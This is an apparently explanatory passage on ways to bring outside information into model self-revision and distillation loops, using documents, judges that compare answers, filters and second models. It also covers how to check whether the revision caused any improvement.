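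The method needs access to the judge's internal probabilities. When Magistrali and colleagues had the judge state its choice in words instead, as most developers would, the effect was weaker and often went in the wrong direction. A reviser can pass much more information into the training data than either kind of judge, because it chooses every word of the rewrite.

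## How can outside information be brought into the loop?

An answer key is the most direct source of outside information, and several of the critique experiments used one. But a developer who already had the right answer to every question would have little need for a reviser. Most remedies use something less than a full answer key, such as a document, a judge that can compare two answers, or a second model with different strengths.

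### A document that only one model sees

*GATES* (Stein, Huang and Goldstein, 2026) uses one model as both tutor and student. The tutor answers each question eight times with the source document in its prompt, and the student answers the same question without the document. If at least four of the tutor's answers agree, the student trains on the tutor's full solutions that reached the most common answer, except any that mention the document. Otherwise, it skips the question.

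The document is the outside information. With it, the model got 70.1% of the training questions right, compared with 35.8% without it. The vote adds no further information about the truth, but it can remove slips. The table shows the student's accuracy without the document, on held-out questions and on four public mathematics benchmarks:

| | Held-out questions | Benchmarks, single answer | Benchmarks, majority of eight |
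|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46% | – | 20.2% |
| Trained on all the tutor's solutions | 54% | 40.3% | 32.3% |
| Trained only where the tutor's answers agreed | 62% | 40.0% | 35.4% |

Much of the gain came without the vote. The vote's eight-point advantage on the 50 held-out questions amounts to only four questions. The reference answers were the majority answers of a larger model from the same Qwen family, so a mistake common to both models would count as right. On the benchmarks, which have answer keys, the vote made no difference to single answers. The comparison may understate what voting can do, though, because Stein and colleagues had already dropped questions on which fewer than five of the tutor's eight answers agreed.

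The method requires eight long answers per question and discards every question without a consensus. In the leap-year case, a reviser with an almanac could correct the length of February 1900. If the almanac misprinted that length, all eight answers might repeat the error. The method also requires short final answers that a program can compare, so it couldn't choose among eight essays on whether a war was just.

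Information that helps a tutor doesn't always reach the student. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with the reference solution recovered the right answer from 77% of failed attempts, compared with 37% without it. But a student that never sees the solution can't fully match predictions that depend on it. At best, it can learn the average of those predictions over all the solutions the tutor might have seen. Students in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) sometimes referred to "the given solution" when they hadn't been given one. In *Search-E1* (2026), which trains models to look things up, showing the tutor the final answer left the student worse off than no distillation at all, because a tutor that has the answer has little need to search.

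The information has to include something the student can learn to do for itself. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) tested this with arithmetic problems in base 9. After training, up to 89% of the student's calculations were in base 9 when the tutor had full reference solutions, but below 4% were when it had only the final answers.

### A judge that chooses between answers

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, start with a dataset of flawed answers and improve it in rounds:

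1. They split the data into halves and train a model on each.
2. Each model answers the questions in the half it did not train on.
3. A judge compares each new answer with the existing one.
4. Where the judge prefers the new answer, it replaces the old one, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset per round.
5. They train a new model from scratch on the revised data.

The split matters because a model tends to repeat the answers it trained on, including the wrong ones. If a mistake appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half has a good chance of correcting it. If the leap-year error is in both halves, both models will learn it and neither will produce the right answer.

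In the main experiments, a small model wrote the flawed answers, and the judge was another small model. The outside information came from the judge's training on correct answers to other questions. When Ye and colleagues replaced answers without consulting the judge, performance fell on all their tasks. With the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.5% on GSM8K after one round, 38.5% after three and 37.9% after four. Direct preference optimisation, which used the same kind of judgements to train the model instead of repairing its data, fell from 35.9% to 34.1% over four rounds.

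They also tried the method with people. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and spent up to a minute on each comparison. In both rounds, the workers preferred the model's answer to the human one, with at least moderate confidence, for more than 20% of the questions. For example, one worker who was asked to explain "random forest" described a kind of woodland, and the replacement correctly described a machine learning method.

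Ye and colleagues argue that the data will improve as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. That is true if the new answers are right at least as often as the old ones, but a weaker reviser's answers usually aren't. In the running example with independent errors, the reviser is right and the teacher wrong on 70 questions, and the reverse is true on 270. If the judge picks the right answer with probability *q*, the data improve only if

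$$70q > 270(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q > 0.794.$$

A judge that is right 90% of the time would accept 63 of the corrections and 27 of the mistakes, which raises the number of correct answers from 900 to 936. If the reviser shares all the teacher's errors, even a perfect judge can only keep the teacher's answers.

Each round requires three training runs and a large batch of comparisons. The human experiment shows that the method also works on open-ended instructions, but "better" then means whatever the judge prefers. Over many rounds, a biased judge's preferences would come to dominate the dataset.

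### Dropping the answers that two models dispute

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, generate new mathematics problems on topics where a model is weak. In one experiment, they used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to supply the answers. They describe it as generally weaker than the model it was helping to train, a Qwen2.5-7B model that had already gone through reinforcement learning.

They keep a problem only if more than half of the labelling model's answers agree and the model in training gives the same answer in at least a quarter of its own attempts. To see how well this works, they applied the filters to the 500 problems of MATH-500, where the right answers are known. The counts below follow from their percentages:

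| | Problems kept | Right labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per problem | 500 | 403 | 97 |
| Most common answer | 500 | 427 | 73 |
| Only if more than half agree | 444 | 419 | 25 |
| Only if the model in training also agrees | 407 | 397 | 10 |

The last filter removed 15 of the 25 remaining wrong labels and only 22 of the 419 right ones. It works because the model in training rarely makes the same mistakes as the labelling model. A reviser distilled from its teacher may share the teacher's mistakes more often.

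The filter also discards the corrections that would help the model in training most. If a teacher always answers that February 1900 had 29 days, a reviser's correct answer of 28 will never pass. The method works better on topics where the teacher is sometimes right, and it requires many attempts from both models.

After training on problems labelled this way, the model's score rose from 92.0% to 93.6% on GSM8K and from 13.8% to 17.5% on AIME 2024. In the paper's main experiment, a similar model that continued training on its old problems scored 92.0% and 14.5%, so the new problems probably helped. But the labelling model, supposedly the weaker of the two, scored higher than the model in training on GSM8K and in six of the seven branches of MATH-500, and lower only on geometry and AIME. Its specialised mathematical training was the outside information, and Liang and colleagues found that the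 labelling model did better than the model in training on 16.4% of the MATH-500 problems.

On questions of opinion, a filter like this would keep whatever both models tend to write, which favours conventional views whether or not they are well founded.

### An assistant without the teacher's bias

An outside model can also edit the teacher's data directly. The assistant model did this in Liu and colleagues' study of judges trained on GPT-4's verdicts. The first column shows how often the trained judge preferred a better answer to a deliberately flawed one written by GPT-4. The second shows the judge's accuracy on Reward-Bench, a general test of judging.

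| Training data for the judge | Flawed GPT-4 answers rejected | Reward-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4's verdicts and reasons | 18.2% | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts and reasons | 36.0% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4's, revised with Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4's, revised with GPT-3.5 | 39.1% | 94.7% |

Leaving GPT-4 out reduced the bias almost as much as revising its data with Qwen, but revision let the judge keep more of the accuracy it gained from GPT-4. Even the best judge here chose the flawed answer about 60% of the time. GPT-3.5 worked well as an assistant although it comes from the same company as GPT-4, so an assistant from the same company can work if it doesn't have the particular bias.

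The assistant's instructions also affected the result. The judge rejected 32.0% of the flawed answers when GPT-3.5 only rephrased GPT-4's reasons, and 39.1%, the figure in the table, when GPT-3.5 first had to list the serious flaws in both answers.

Apart from the extra model calls, the main drawback is the need for tuning. The step that removes doubtful verdicts keeps one only if the two answers differ in estimated quality by more than a threshold. The judge rejected 27.7% of the flawed answers with a looser threshold and 23.9% with a stricter one. Finding the right threshold took test questions with known answers. Questions of taste have no known answers, and on these an assistant may replace the teacher's preferences with its own.

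### Which answers are worth checking?

To find out whether a loop is adding anything, a developer needs a person, a program or a reliable source outside the loop to check some of the answers. Even a few checks can be very useful. Revision can change a dataset's accuracy only where it changes an answer, so it makes sense to check the changed answers first.

The reviser that fixes 30% of the teacher's errors and breaks 5% of its right answers changes 75 of the 1,000 answers. Checking all 75 reveals 30 fixes and 45 breaks. Checking 75 answers at random would reveal only about two fixes and three breaks, too few to tell whether the reviser helps. Even a gap as large as 30 to 45 would occur by chance about one time in ten, so it would be sensible to check the changes in a second batch.

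The 925 unchanged answers still include 70 errors, so a random sample of 200 of these answers would contain about 15 errors. Without checking such a sample, a developer could mistake a reviser that misses the same errors as the teacher for a careful one that had little to correct.

Reporting fixes and breaks separately also shows whether a reviser made useful corrections when the total score fell. A fall from 900 right answers to 885 could mean 30 fixes and 45 breaks, or no fixes and 15 breaks. A good judge could keep the fixes and reject the breaks in the first case, but would have no fixes to keep in the second.

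### Did the revision cause the improvement?

Extra training alone can improve a model, so a better successor doesn't prove that the revision helped. The simplest control is to train a second copy of the successor in the same way on the teacher's unrevised answers.

A placebo is a stricter control. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, trained models to match a frozen copy of themselves that could see the answer to each problem. In some runs they deliberately gave the copy wrong answers. The figures are average accuracy on four sets of competition problems, in per cent:

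| Answer shown to the frozen copy | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo-3-7B-Think |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.0 | 63.5 |
| Correct answer | 39.9 | 57.4 |
| Wrong answer, changed by a fixed rule | 42.2 | 58.9 |
| Wrong answer, changed at random | 40.8 | 56.9 |

The last two rows make it hard to conclude that the correct answers taught Qwen something, because wrong answers worked just as well and OLMo got worse in every case. In a separate comparison across five models, showing the copy the solution to an unrelated problem did less harm than showing it the right answer alone. A full solution to the right problem did best, so the content of the information can matter. The size of the gap between the copy's predictions and the model's did not predict whether accuracy would rise.

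*Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar insensitivity with a different training method. Its model scored 77.3% on AIME 2024 when the copy had the full reasoning and 76.8% when it had only the answer. But every variant included the correct answer, so the paper did not test whether a wrong answer would have worked as well.

For a reviser that works from documents, the equivalent placebo is an irrelevant document of similar length. If the successor improves as much with the irrelevant document as with the real one, the facts in the real document didn't cause the improvement.

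### Outside revisers and outside judges

If the checked answers show that the reviser leaves most of the teacher's errors uncorrected, those errors might be too hard for any model of its size, or the reviser might have inherited them. Running a reviser from another model family on the same drafts helps distinguish these explanations. If it fixes errors that the distilled reviser misses, and is no more capable overall, inheritance is the more likely cause. If neither fixes them, the cause remains unclear, because models from different families share many mistakes.

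The judge of the final successor should also be unrelated to the teacher, because a related judge can overrate outputs that resemble its own. In their work on preference leakage, Li and colleagues found the strongest favouritism towards the smallest students, perhaps because small models mainly learn surface features such as format. They also compared AlpacaEval, a leaderboard judged by GPT-4, with LMArena, which uses human votes. GPT-4 ranked one place higher on AlpacaEval, and three Vicuna models, which the paper treats as GPT-4's students, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher. The sample is small, but the difference is in the same direction as in the controlled experiments.

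Some bias can be corrected afterwards. Adjusting a GPT-4 judge's scores with a held-out set of examples cut its measured bias towards its students from 17.8 to 7.3, while instructing it to be fair did not help. The correction still depends on people, because measuring the bias took human judgements.

A judge's scores will rise even if the successor is only learning to match the judge's preferences. Agreement among answers is also an unreliable sign of progress, because training on majority answers increases it whether or not those answers are right.

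If nobody can establish the right answer, fix and break rates are meaningless, and comparison with an unrevised control can show only which successor people prefer. But parts of such an answer may still be checkable. For example, an essay about whether a war was just will contain dates, quotations and casualty figures, and a developer can count how many of those the reviser corrected and how many it got wrong.
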